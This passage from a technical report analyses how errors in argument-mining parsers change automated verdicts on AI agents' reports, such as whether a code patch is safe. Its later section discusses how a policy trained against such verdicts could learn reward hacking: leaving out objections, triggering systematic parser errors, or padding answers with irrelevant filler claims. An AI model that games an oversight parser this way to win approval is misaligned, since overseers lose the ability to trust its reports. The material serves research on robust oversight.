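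The annotators agreed closely on these edges, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.919 (like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). The best of five language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 0.677 against the human annotation, with an F1 of 0.646. GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.574. In the parliamentary debates, it was hard to tell a model's mistake from a second valid reading. Here the annotators rarely saw a second reading, so most of the gap between the models and the annotators is probably model error.

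The human agreement figure may be unusually high because the annotators helped design the labels and because a calculation usually has more definite premises than a political speech does. Lee and colleagues later used language models to annotate traces about debatable questions, such as whether to ban flag burning, but the agreement figure doesn't cover those traces. An agent's report on whether a patch is safe probably has less definite premises than a calculation but more definite ones than a speech.

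The same study also includes a higher score, an F1 of 0.869 between the model's annotations of 30 traces and a person's corrected versions of them. Lee and colleagues expect that annotating from scratch would give a lower score. Someone who corrects an existing graph may accept an edge they wouldn't have drawn, and may overlook one that is missing. An overseer who asks reviewers to spot-check a parser's graphs could get too high a score for the same reason.

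Reasoning traces also contain moves that essay corpora don't label. A model may assume something in order to disprove it, or try an approach and abandon it. Lee and colleagues found 161 proofs by contradiction and more than 2,500 cases of models working through alternative assumptions. A parser trained on essays might treat each assumption as a claim. About 80% of the models' wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, so a parser that wrongly connected them could make a sound answer look badly supported.

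An overseer also cannot apply DF-QuAD directly to these graphs. All edges run from earlier steps to later ones, so an attack edge points from the original statement to the one that corrects it, whereas in an argument graph it would point the other way. Software could reverse those edges, but it would also have to handle plans, doubts and changes of approach, which are not simply support or attack.

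These traces are even more sparsely linked than the 30-claim report. Each step has between 1.3 and 2 incoming edges on average, however long the trace is. One model, QwQ-32B, averaged about 456 steps on competition mathematics problems, which gives over 100,000 possible pairs of an earlier and a later step, and fewer than 1% of those pairs would have an edge. A classifier with the false-link rate assumed above would add about 18,000 false edges to a trace with fewer than a thousand real ones. Lee and colleagues avoid judging every pair separately by asking the model to find all the incoming edges for one step at a time.

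### Whether newer models make the scores obsolete

Most of these scores come from models that are no longer the best available, and better models have usually scored higher. In 2024, a combination of BERT and ChatGPT-4 correctly labelled 68.5% of the sentences in UKP and 89.5% of those in Args.me. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, GPT-5.2 scored about 10 points higher on UKP and 2 points higher on Args.me. On the reasoning traces, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.535 for edges, and its successor Gemini 3 Flash had 0.583. Current models are stronger again and would very likely beat all of these figures.

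Large models should help most with unfamiliar text. Feger and colleagues studied small models that learned the task from about a thousand sentences per dataset, whereas a large model can already recognize an argument about software. The finding that the small models "learn datasets, not arguments" is therefore weak evidence about a frontier model working from a prompt, but it is still a good reason to be careful with a small classifier fine-tuned to save money.

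Sparse links are a harder problem. To reach 90% precision on the 30-claim report while still finding 81% of the links, a classifier comparing every pair could wrongly link only two or three of the 841 unlinked pairs. Its false-link rate would have to fall from the assumed 17.5% to about 0.3%. A current model might reach that rate, especially if it could read the whole report instead of judging isolated pairs, but a higher score on a balanced test wouldn't show that it had.

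Better models also won't settle disagreements between annotators. Even a model that interpreted the parliamentary debates perfectly would lose marks wherever the final label recorded only one of two reasonable readings. GPT-5.2 lost marks for reasonable answers on some of the sentences about abortion. As models improve, such cases are likely to make up a larger share of their apparent errors, and the benchmarks will be less useful for judging which parser is better.

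The best model may not be the one that does the parsing. Cunningham and colleagues built their graphs with Claude Haiku, which scored 68%, because Sonnet cost more. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 to annotate 1,260 reasoning traces, or roughly $2 each. A company might pay that to review one important software change. But a developer who wanted verdicts on a million texts during training would pay about $2 million at the same price, and would have a strong reason to choose a cheaper, less accurate parser.

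## How extraction errors change the verdict

A parser can get many edges wrong without changing the verdict, or reverse it with a single mistake. The outcome depends on where the error falls in the graph, which semantics the overseer uses, and how close the claim was to the threshold.

### One wrong edge

In the correct graph for the patch report, "all tests pass" (S, base score 0.6) supports the claim that the patch is safe (C, 0.5), and the exposed log file (A, 0.8) attacks that claim. DF-QuAD gives C a strength of 0.4, so the verdict is to reject the claim. There are eight ways to mislabel one pair of components in this graph without creating a loop.

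| The parser's mistake | Strength of C | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses A's attack on C | 0.80 | Accepted |
| Reads A's attack on C as support | 0.96 | Accepted |
| Invents an attack from S on A | 0.64 | Accepted |
| Invents support from A for S | 0.56 | Accepted |
| Invents support from S for A | 0.34 | Rejected |
| Invents an attack from A on S | 0.16 | Rejected |
| Misses S's support for C | 0.10 | Rejected |
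| Reads S's support for C as an attack | 0.04 | Rejected |

Half of these mistakes cause the patch to be approved. Missing the attack has the same effect as leaving the log file out of the report. If the parser labels the attack as support, the leaked passwords count as the strongest reason to deploy the patch, the two reasons have a joint strength of 0.92, and C rises to 0.96.

An irrelevant sentence can do similar damage. Suppose the report also mentions that the team updated the licence header, in a sentence with a base score of 0.5. If the parser labels it an attack on A, the strength of A drops to 0.4 and C rises to 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as when the developer showed that the build script deletes the log file, because DF-QuAD uses only the scores and the edges. If the parser instead labels the sentence as support for C, the support for C and the attack on it tie at 0.8, and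 C scores 0.5, which is just enough to pass.

The correct verdict is rejection, so every error that flips it leads to a false acceptance. Adding the build script (D), which attacks A, raises the correct strength of C from 0.4 to 0.6, and different errors then flip the verdict. Missing D's attack on A returns C to 0.4, and missing S's support lowers it to 0.3. In both cases the overseer rejects a sound claim.

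Cunningham and colleagues classify arguments in parliamentary debates by counting the attacks on the path from an argument to the proposal. The argument is pro if the number is even and con if it is odd. D attacks an attacker of the patch, so it is a pro argument. This classification helps to predict the direction of an error. If the graph is a tree, then under DF-QuAD losing a con argument can never lower the claim's strength, and losing a pro argument can never raise it.

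*Dung's semantics satisfy attack removal monotonicity* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2020) proves a related result for semantics without support or scores: removing an attack on an argument never worsens that argument's status under grounded or preferred semantics. A parser whose only mistake is missing objections to the main claim will therefore never cause a false rejection. It can still cause a false acceptance, which is usually the worse error in a safety review.

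### Errors further from the claim

Suppose a reviewer answers D by pointing out that the build script doesn't run for urgent releases (E, base score 0.6). Now E attacks D, D attacks A, and A attacks C. Grounded semantics accepts E because nothing attacks it, so it rejects D, accepts A, and rejects C. In general, the claim at the end of such a chain is accepted only if the chain has an even number of attackers.

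When the parser misses one link in a chain of attacks, every attacker beyond that link stops counting toward the verdict. The grounded verdict flips if the number of attackers lost is odd. The last column gives the DF-QuAD results, which also include S.

| Missed attack | Attackers that drop out | Grounded verdict on C | DF-QuAD strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Rejected | 0.48 |
| E on D | E | Accepted | 0.60 |
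| D on A | D and E | Rejected | 0.40 |
| A on C | A, D and E | Accepted | 0.80 |

The two semantics agree on every verdict here, but they treat distance differently. Under DF-QuAD, the effect of losing E is E's strength multiplied by the base scores of D, A and C:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12.

Each further step multiplies the effect by another number no greater than 1. If every base score were 0.5, losing an attacker ten steps away would change the claim's strength by less than 0.001. Under grounded semantics, the effect doesn't shrink with distance, so a missed link at the far end of a chain of a hundred attacks flips the verdict just as a missed link next to the claim does. Attacks also affect distant claims under the support-based semantics that Cakar and Kristensson use.

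This is a reason to use gradual semantics when the parser is unreliable and the arguments are deep. The reason is weaker for shallow graphs like the patch report's, where nearly every edge is close to the claim.

### Errors that do no harm

Some errors can't affect the verdict, wherever the threshold is. DF-QuAD and many related semantics satisfy a principle that Kampik and colleagues call directionality, which means that adding an edge can affect only the component it points to and those reachable from it. If the patch report has a side discussion about documentation with no path to C, the parser can get every edge within that discussion wrong without changing the verdict on the patch.

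Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the parser invents both a supporter and an attacker of C, each with a strength of 0.5. The gap between the two sides halves, from 0.2 to 0.1, but the attackers are still stronger. C's score rises from 0.4 to 0.45, and C is still rejected. When the claim's base score is 0.5, adding an equally strong supporter and attacker can shrink one side's lead but never reverse it.

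A wrong edge from a weak component also does little damage. If the licence sentence had a base score of 0.05, reading it as an attack on A would raise C only to 0.42. *MArgE* shows how a component might get such a low score. A separate language model rates each argument's factual accuracy and its relevance to the claim it is meant to bear on. In one example, it gives two obviously hallucinated arguments a score of 0.05. If a parser's user scored components in the same way, a sentence that the parser had wrongly attached to A might get a low score because it is irrelevant, which would reduce the effect of the extraction error. Scoring wouldn't help with missed edges, since no score can restore an attack that isn't in the graph.

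Other errors look harmless but can still change the verdict. In the University of Bologna master's thesis *A Multi-Agent LLM Pipeline for Argument Mining on Legal Judgments*, Banihashemi (2026) describes a "transitivity trap" in which a model links a premise directly to a distant conclusion and skips the steps between. A reader might accept such a link because the premise does support the conclusion indirectly. Suppose the patch report includes a new sentence saying that the tests ran on the final build. The sentence supports S and has a base score of 0.4. It raises S to 0.76 and C to 0.48, and the patch is still rejected. If the parser also draws a direct edge from the new sentence to C, DF-QuAD counts the same reason twice, so C rises to 0.53 and the patch passes.

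### Several errors at once

A parser will almost always make some mistakes on a long report. If it finds 81% of the true links, as assumed earlier, and its errors are independent, it has about a 0.2% chance of finding all 29 links in a 30-claim report. Nearly every verdict on such a report would rest on an incomplete graph, so its reliability would depend on whether the missing links were needed.

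Suppose the supporters of a claim have a joint strength of 0.8, the claim's base score is 0.5, and three separate problems count against it. If each problem has a strength of 0.5, all three together reach 0.875 and defeat the claim, but any two reach only 0.75. The parser has to find all three attacks. Cakar and Kristensson's best classifier found 83.7% of the attacks in short texts. At that rate, the chance of finding all three is

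0.837³ ≈ 0.59.

The overseer would wrongly accept the claim about four times in ten, even with no other errors. This is much less likely if the problems are more serious, because the overseer can then reject the claim even when the graph is missing some attacks. Two attacks are enough for rejection if each has a strength of 0.6, and one is enough at 0.9.

| Share of attacks found | All three needed | Any two enough | Any one enough |
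|---|---|---|---|
| 83.7% | 59% | 93% | 99.6% |
| 70% | 34% | 78% | 97% |
| 43% | 8% | 40% | 81% |

The 70% in the second row is the recall of the smaller classifier in Cakar and Kristensson's pipeline. The last row roughly reflects performance on student essays, where the best F1 for attacks was about 0.43. Even a poor parser usually catches a claim with several fatal flaws, but it is likely to pass one that fails only because of several moderate problems.

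These figures assume that missing one attack doesn't make the parser more likely to miss another. In practice its errors are probably correlated. The three problems may all appear in the same "known issues" section, or all lack a word such as "however". In the extreme case, the parser finds either all the attacks or none, and every figure in the first row becomes 83.7%. Correlation therefore helps when the verdict depends on finding every attack, but hurts when finding one would be enough. It then removes most of the benefit of redundancy, and the chance of missing all three fatal flaws in a claim rises from 0.4% to as much as 16%.

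Invented attacks can instead cause a claim to be wrongly rejected, especially under grounded semantics. Suppose that nine of the other 29 components in the long report bear on the main claim, and that the parser has a 1% chance of wrongly drawing an attack on the claim from each of the remaining 20. The chance of at least one invented attack is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If nothing in the graph counters that attack, the claim is rejected.

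*On Looking for Local Expansion Invariants in Argumentation Semantics* (2018) proposes a general measure of this kind of sensitivity, a graph's robustness, defined as the number of changes the graph can withstand before the result of the semantics changes. If we apply this measure to a single verdict under grounded semantics, a rejected claim can be more robust than an accepted one. If three unanswered objections defeat a claim, the parser has to miss all three before the claim stands. But one new unanswered attack is always enough to defeat an accepted claim, however many reasons support it.

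### Why edge scores don't settle verdict accuracy

A parser that misses the edge from S but finds the other gold edge in the patch graph, and adds no false ones, has an F1 of 0.67 over both edges. A parser that misses the edge from A instead gets the same F1, but only one of these two errors leads to the wrong verdict.

The gap between F1 and verdict accuracy can be much wider in a larger graph. A parser that finds 28 of 29 links and invents none has an F1 of 0.98, but the verdict is wrong if the missing link is the only serious objection to the claim. If a parser finds only that objection, it gets the verdict right with an F1 of 0.07. Macro F1 is a somewhat better guide because it gives more weight to attacks, but it still gives an attack on a side issue the same weight as an attack on the main claim.

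*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers gave four language models debates as numbered lists of arguments, without the relations between them. The models had to write out which arguments attacked or supported which others, and also rank the arguments by strength. The researchers then compared each ranking with one computed from the human-annotated graph using QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, with a base score of 0.5 for every argument.

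The debates came from the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men* and from Debatepedia, an encyclopedia of pro and con arguments. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The table gives averages for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Debates | Worked examples in the prompt | Edge F1 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
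| *Twelve Angry Men* | None | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| *Twelve Angry Men* | One | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| *Twelve Angry Men* | Three | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Debatepedia | None | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Debatepedia | One | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Debatepedia | Three | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Sanayei and colleagues conclude that better edges are associated with better rankings, and the last row is consistent with that. But in both sets of debates, the first worked example raised edge F1 by 0.23 and hardly changed the ranking. The models produced the rankings themselves and may not have used their own lists of edges. Running QuAD on those lists would have shown how much the extraction errors mattered. The models date from 2024, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

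*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) computes argument rankings from the extracted relations. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each scored how strongly every argument in a debate attacked every other. A fixed formula then lowered an argument's strength according to its attackers and raised it according to the arguments that attacked those attackers. Only the model supplying the attack scores varied.

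Rankings computed from two different models' edges had an average tau of about 0.62, roughly twice the agreement the models reached when they ranked the arguments directly. This favours computed verdicts, but about 19% of argument pairs still came out in opposite orders, and two models' lists of the three strongest arguments overlapped by only about half. An overseer who switched to another parser could expect some different results from the same text and formula. The study can't show which model's edges were better, because it measured agreement rather than accuracy, and models with similar training could make the same mistakes.

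### Tracing errors through a pipeline

Banihashemi's thesis separates the errors a parser makes at each step from those it inherits from earlier steps. Its pipeline uses five language-model agents to analyze European Court of Justice rulings on state aid. The agents find the argumentative sentences, label them as premises or conclusions, classify the premises in two further ways, and draw the support and attack links. A rule-based check then flags problems such as conclusions with no links.

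Banihashemi scored each step on ten rulings under three conditions. In the first, the agents ran in sequence and passed on their mistakes. In the second, Banihashemi scored a step only where the earlier steps had been right. In the third, each agent received the human labels as input. These are the pooled F1 scores for Gemini with worked examples in the prompt.

| Step | Whole pipeline | Earlier steps correct | Human labels as input |
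|---|---|---|---|
| Premise or conclusion (macro F1) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support links | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Attack links | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Earlier mistakes explain most of the difference for the premise and conclusion labels, but very little of the poor results on links. Even when given perfect components, the model got fewer than half of the support links right by this measure and found almost no attacks. The rulings contain only 21 gold attacks, so the attack scores are imprecise, but the open model Gemma found none in any condition.

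The thesis doesn't compute verdicts, but if a graph lacks nearly all the real attacks, only an invented attack can defeat a claim. Better component extraction wouldn't fix this, so a developer with limited money would do better to spend it on extracting relations, especially attacks.

The other way to study errors is to add them deliberately. Bąba and Chudziak took 112 human-annotated graphs of short texts and gave each a defect, such as a missing field or a link to a component that didn't exist. They measured whether a language model acting as reviewer noticed the defect, but not how the defect affected the outcome. They also didn't test wrong edge signs or missed attacks. They point out that existing systems compute verdicts from graphs whose base scores and edge signs nobody has checked.

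They also propose running a semantics on each new graph and flagging the graph if its main claim comes out defeated or undecided. For an overseer, this check would flag a graph in which an invented attack defeats a sound claim, but it would pass one in which a missed attack leaves the main claim accepted. It would also flag every graph whose main claim is correctly rejected.

### When a correct graph gives the wrong verdict

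Comparing a parser's verdict with the verdict from a gold graph measures only the error introduced by extraction, and the gold graph's verdict may also be wrong. Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes (2022) tested this in *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks*, using 29 Catalan-language debates from a university tournament, averaging about 4,800 words each. They assumed that extraction was already done and used graphs annotated by people to try to predict which side the jury had scored higher.

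The method merges all the components that follow one line of reasoning into a single argument and treats conflicts between components as attacks. It then uses a semantics to find which sets of arguments can be accepted together, and the side with the greater number of acceptable arguments wins. Preferred semantics reached an F1 of 0.53, below the 0.55 for random guessing. A simpler semantics, which only requires that the accepted arguments don't attack one another, reached 0.48.

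A hybrid method did better, at 0.64. It used the simpler semantics to select arguments and then trained a neural network on their text. Each test covered only six debates, and the researchers averaged three runs, so these numbers are rough. The jury may also have rewarded fluency and other qualities that the graph leaves out. Still, the result suggests that perfect extraction wouldn't guarantee useful verdicts. The hand-encoded graphs in the ArgRank study did much better, though the encoders' own judgment helped.

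A parser would probably make this method worse. A single invented support link would merge two lines of reasoning into one argument, exposed to the attacks on both, and a single missed link could split an argument in two and give that side an extra vote. *Debatrix* (2024), a system in which language models judge debates from the transcript, notes that Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues' model relies heavily on human annotation.

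In *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*, Rocha, Cozman and Villata (2026) present a system that produces a verdict from raw text. It mines the argument graph from an essay, scores the individual arguments, and computes the probability that the essay adequately defends its main point. The essay counts as good if that probability is above a threshold of 50% or 70%. They tested the system on the student essays and on 172 essays written by ChatGPT, which people had annotated for structure and quality. They report that their quality measure aligns well with human judgments.

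That is encouraging, particularly because a model wrote some of the essays. But comparing the final label with a human rating tests the miner, the scorer and the reasoning rule together, so mistakes in one can hide mistakes in another.

The formula they use to derive reference scores for the student essays also shows how much a score can depend on one component. In their worked example, the support for the main claim is worth 93 points out of 100, a counterargument is worth 80 and the rebuttal to it is worth 40. Because the rebuttal is weaker than the counterargument, the essay scores 93 − 80 + 40 = 53, which is good at the 50% threshold and bad at 70%. If an annotator or a parser overlooked the counterargument, the score would be 93, which is good at both thresholds. If only the rebuttal were overlooked, the score would be 13, which is bad at both.

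### Measuring verdict errors directly

The most useful experiment would be to run the same semantics on the mined graph and the gold graph of each text, with the same base scores wherever the components match, and count how often the verdict differs. Nobody appears to have published such a test for reports by AI agents, and the lack of gold graphs for these reports is an obvious obstacle.

Cunningham and colleagues have already defined suitable measures. They built them to compare a debate with its summary, by extracting a graph from each and checking what happened to the proposals under discussion. Three of the measures would work equally well with a gold graph in place of the debate's graph and a mined graph in place of the summary's:

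- **Acceptance** is the share of proposals whose status stays the same under a version of preferred semantics that includes support.
- **Balance** is the share of proposals that stay on the same side of 0.5 under DF-QuAD.
- **Strength accuracy** is the share of proposals whose DF-QuAD strength stays within a chosen margin, such as 0.1.

Applied to single errors in the patch graph, they give different answers.

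| Error | Strength of C (correct: 0.40) | Acceptance preserved | Balance preserved | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's attack on C missed | 0.80 | No | No | No |
| Support from A for S invented | 0.56 | Yes | No | No |
| S's support for C missed | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support from S for A invented | 0.34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For an overseer with a threshold of 0.5, balance is almost the same as verdict accuracy. Strength accuracy gives early warning of verdict errors, since a parser that often shifts claim strengths by 0.3 will eventually shift one across the threshold. Acceptance is the right measure for an overseer who uses preferred semantics, but it can be misleading. It was perfect in both debates that Cunningham and colleagues report, but only because no proposal was acceptable in any of the graphs.

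Across the two debates and two summarising models, 19% to 53% of proposals kept their balance, and 0% to 52% kept their strength to within 0.1. The strength of a proposal on better regulation rose from 0.47 in the debate to 0.89 in Claude Haiku's summary, which kept three supporting arguments and only one attack. Changing the base score of the speakers' arguments from 0.2 to 0.15 or 0.25 moved the balance figures by at most seven points.

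These numbers show how easily a computed strength changes when arguments are missing, but they don't measure parser error. The summaries themselves left arguments out, and the same imperfect parser built both graphs. Comparing two graphs of the same text would remove the first problem, and having people draw one of them would largely remove the second.

A study of that kind would need to report false acceptances and false rejections separately. If 95% of the patches under review are safe, a parser that never finds an attack could produce the right verdict 95% of the time while passing every dangerous patch. The study would also need two human graphs for each report, because annotators often disagree about relations. The rate at which the two graphs lead to different verdicts would be a fair standard for the parser. Even 100 reports would give only a rough estimate. If the mined graph changed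 the verdict on ten of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 17%.

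## Whether a trained model could learn to exploit the parser

The error rates reported so far come from text that nobody wrote to score well with a parser. But if the verdict is used as a training reward, training makes high-scoring text more likely, including text that scores well only because the parser misread it. An error that was rare at the start of training could therefore be common by the end.

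### The error in the reward

Suppose the policy writes a text y. G(y) is the graph that the parser extracts, G*(y) is the graph a careful reader would draw, and V is the strength that the semantics gives the claim under review. The developer rewards the policy with V(G(y)), but the overseer wants to know V(G*(y)), which we can call the merit of the text. The difference is the error term, e(y):

reward = V(G(y)) = V(G*(y)) + e(y)

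The patch report has a merit of 0.4. If the parser misses the log file's attack on the safety claim, the reward is 0.8 and the error is +0.4. If it misses the support from the tests instead, the reward is 0.1 and the error is −0.3.

A policy can also raise its reward without any parser error by leaving the log file out of the report. The merit and the reward are then both 0.8, because merit here measures the argument as written, not whether the patch is safe. When the policy writes the only text under review, leaving out objections is probably the easiest way for it to get a good verdict, and a perfect parser wouldn't prevent this. Parser errors matter more when the developer requires the policy to report problems, or when someone else supplies the objections, as the user does with a list of facts in Cakar and Kristensson's system.

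### Which errors training can exploit

An error can shape the policy only if it depends on something the policy can repeat. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty automatic graders, distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether the response is correct, from systematic errors, which follow some feature of the text, such as a keyword or the formatting. A policy can learn to produce that feature and so cause a systematic error, but it has no way to cause a random one.

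Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose the overseer simply accepts or rejects each text, wrongly accepting 20% of bad texts and wrongly rejecting 10% of sound ones. If these errors are random, a sound text earns 0.9 on average and a bad one earns 0.2. The advantage of writing sound text shrinks from 1 to

1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7

but training still pushes in the right direction. Now suppose the wrongly accepted 20% are exactly the bad texts that share one feature of style. A bad text with that feature always earns 1, which is more than the 0.9 that a sound text earns. The error rates are the same as before, but the best strategy is now to write bad text in that style.

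*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments on this difference. Systematic errors delayed training, made it level off or made it collapse, depending on their type. A parser's F1 score therefore isn't enough to predict what training against that parser would do.

For a policy to learn to exploit a parser error, four conditions have to hold:

1. The error is systematic, so that some feature of the text predicts it.
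2. The policy can reach the error, meaning that it sometimes produces the feature without being taught to.
3. The error pays more than honest improvement, or pays as much for less work.
4. The parser stays fixed for long enough. If the developer keeps correcting it, an exploit may stop paying before it becomes common.

Argument parsers seem to meet the first condition at least partly. Their errors vary with the distance between components, whether words such as "because" are present, and the kind of text. Older evidence also suggests that models can score well on arguments by relying on superficial features. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a test on which BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Statistical cues in the dataset accounted for the whole result, and every model fell to chance on a version designed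 to make those cues useless. *Dissecting Content and Context in Argumentative Relation Analysis* (2019) tested relation classifiers after shuffling or removing the text around each component. It recommends training them on the components alone, so that they have to use the content. Current models understand far more than BERT did, but GPT-5.2's errors still clustered around particular constructions, such as concessions.

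The second condition can be met even if the feature is rare. If one text in a thousand has the feature and training samples eight texts per task, about 0.8% of tasks will produce an example. Over 10,000 tasks, that gives about 80 chances to reinforce the feature, and each time training does so, later texts become more likely to have it.

The patch illustrates the third condition. If the coding model removes the log file, the safety claim scores 0.8. Without that repair, the claim still scores 0.8 if the parser misses the attack, and 0.96 if the parser misreads the attack as support.

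### How much of the gain is error

Suppose a policy writes many reports on the same task, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Merit and error vary independently from report to report, both follow a normal distribution, and error has half the spread of merit. If merit has a variance of 1, then error has a variance of 0.25 and the reward has a variance of 1.25. The share of any gain in reward that comes from error is, on average,

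0.25 / 1.25 = one fifth.

The table gives the expected gains over an average report, in standard deviations of merit.

| Reports to choose from | Gain in reward | Part that is merit | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

With a perfect parser, the best of 100 reports would have a merit of 2.51, so the errors remove about a tenth of the possible improvement. A less accurate parser would lose more. If the standard deviation of the error equals that of merit, half the gain in score is error, and if it is twice as large, four fifths is error. This rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which shows that selection pressure divides between merit and noise in proportion to their variances. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal model to relate a reward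 model's accuracy to the merit lost when a policy optimises against it.

This example involves choosing among finished reports, so even random parser errors matter. If a parser's output varies from run to run, as Pirozelli and colleagues found with theirs, the winning report wins partly because the parser happened to err in its favor. A second run on the same report would produce a new random error, so on average that advantage would disappear. A policy trained on the winning reports would learn only the part of the error that they had in common.

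The model is also optimistic, because under its assumptions merit always rises with reward. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, merit did not always rise with reward, and independent noise can't explain that. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that optimising an imperfect reward typically improves behaviour at first, then makes it worse past some threshold. It also cites a proof that, whatever the true goal, no non-trivial substitute reward is guaranteed to be unhackable. The proof rules out a guarantee for any parser, but it doesn't show that a particular policy would find an exploit.

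### Experiments on argument parsers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a policy on verdicts computed from a mined argument graph and checks whether it learns to exploit the miner. Existing tests of argument miners are static. For example, *Perturbations and Subpopulations for Testing Robustness in Token-Based Argument Unit Recognition* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2022) uses altered text to test how robustly models recognise arguments. Such tests can reveal a weakness in a miner, but they don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit it during training.

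Freedman and colleagues came closest, by training a language model to write arguments for and against a claim. The model earned 100 points if the claim's strength under DF-QuAD fell in the range that matched the claim's true label, and fewer the further it fell outside. Output that the software couldn't divide into supporting and attacking arguments earned −1,000 points.

The training had little effect. When an untrained model scored the arguments, accuracy rose from 0.585 to 0.591 on one set of claims and from 0.406 to 0.426 on another. With the trained scorers, accuracy fell slightly. One explanation Freedman and colleagues suggest is that the scorer had learned from different arguments than the ones the trained model wrote.

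This experiment is a limited test of exploitation. The model labelled its own arguments as supporting or attacking, so there was no parser to mislead. The reward also depended on the true label, so overrated arguments increased it only when they led to the right verdict. The model could still have chosen an answer first and then written whatever arguments the scorer would rate highly for that side, but nobody tested for this. ArgRank's reward did depend on extracted edges, but its training changed the debaters too little to be informative.

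In another experiment, the trained model was the miner itself. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small Llama model several tasks, including whether a sentence supports a scientific claim, contradicts it or does neither. About 98% of the examples were "neither". When the researchers removed the part of the reward that checked the consistency of the model's reasoning, accuracy on this task rose from 71.0% to 99.5%, but F1 fell from 43.2 to 33.3.

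They call this consistent with a model that always gives the most common answer. If 99.5% of the test answers are "neither", a model that always answers "neither" has an F1 of 0.9975 on that class and 0 on the other two. The average is 0.3325, which matches the reported 33.25 to two decimal places. Such a miner would never find an attack, even with 99.5% accuracy.

A direct experiment seems feasible. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives a judge known biases and studies how they lead to exploitation during training. Researchers could give a parser known biases in the same way. They could then adapt a measure from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores. A fixed bias in the judge adds a constant to this gap, so a gap that widens during training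 is a sign of exploitation. For a parser, they would measure the gap between the verdicts on the mined graph and on a careful reader's graph.

### Rewards that count claims

The nearest evidence from actual training comes from rewards for factual accuracy. A program called VeriScore extracts the verifiable claims from an answer, searches the web for evidence and counts how many claims the evidence supports. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a fast version of it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found that rewarding precision, the share of claims with support, taught the model to give much shorter and less detailed answers, since it is easier to state one correct fact than fifty.

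Rewarding detail created a different problem. When asked who a certain immigration lawyer was, the model gave his profession and then many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore added a relevance term to the reward, based on whether a language model judged the answer better than a reference answer. They compared several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

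| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

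The third row has the best precision and the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues examined those answers and found that true but less relevant general statements had inflated the scores. But the training also cut unsupported claims by more than half. The error-term model predicts this pattern, in which merit and error rise together. A developer who looked only at the reward couldn't tell how much of its rise came from each.

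Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained five factuality methods, including this one, on the same Llama model. They call supported but irrelevant claims "filler claims". For the methods that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler. The reward designed by Chen and colleagues rose with the number of filler claims, even though it included a relevance term.

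The incentive is clear, but the evidence that the retrained model followed it is mixed. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision by 4.1 points on biographies, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model, and by 15.3 points on more general questions, compared with 12.7. The retraining was only about a tenth as long as the original, and the reward hardly moved, so the model may not have had time to learn much. The estimate of two fifths may be too high, because when two people checked a sample, only 55% of the claims the relevance filter had removed were irrelevant.

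The same check suggests that VeriScore's main weakness was crediting claims nobody had asked for, rather than errors in extraction or verification. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted, so it seldom credited an unsupported one. It was correct on only 65% of the claims it rejected. Scoring also had random error, since two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

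Other studies suggest that the outcome depends on both the reward and the model. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a VeriScore reward as a baseline, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 61.5 to 68.0 but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 60.6 to 59.9. The score counts both precision and the number of supported claims, so the smaller model neither improved nor successfully gamed the measure. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards based on FActScore, an older measure of the same kind, consistently raised precision but reduced coverage.

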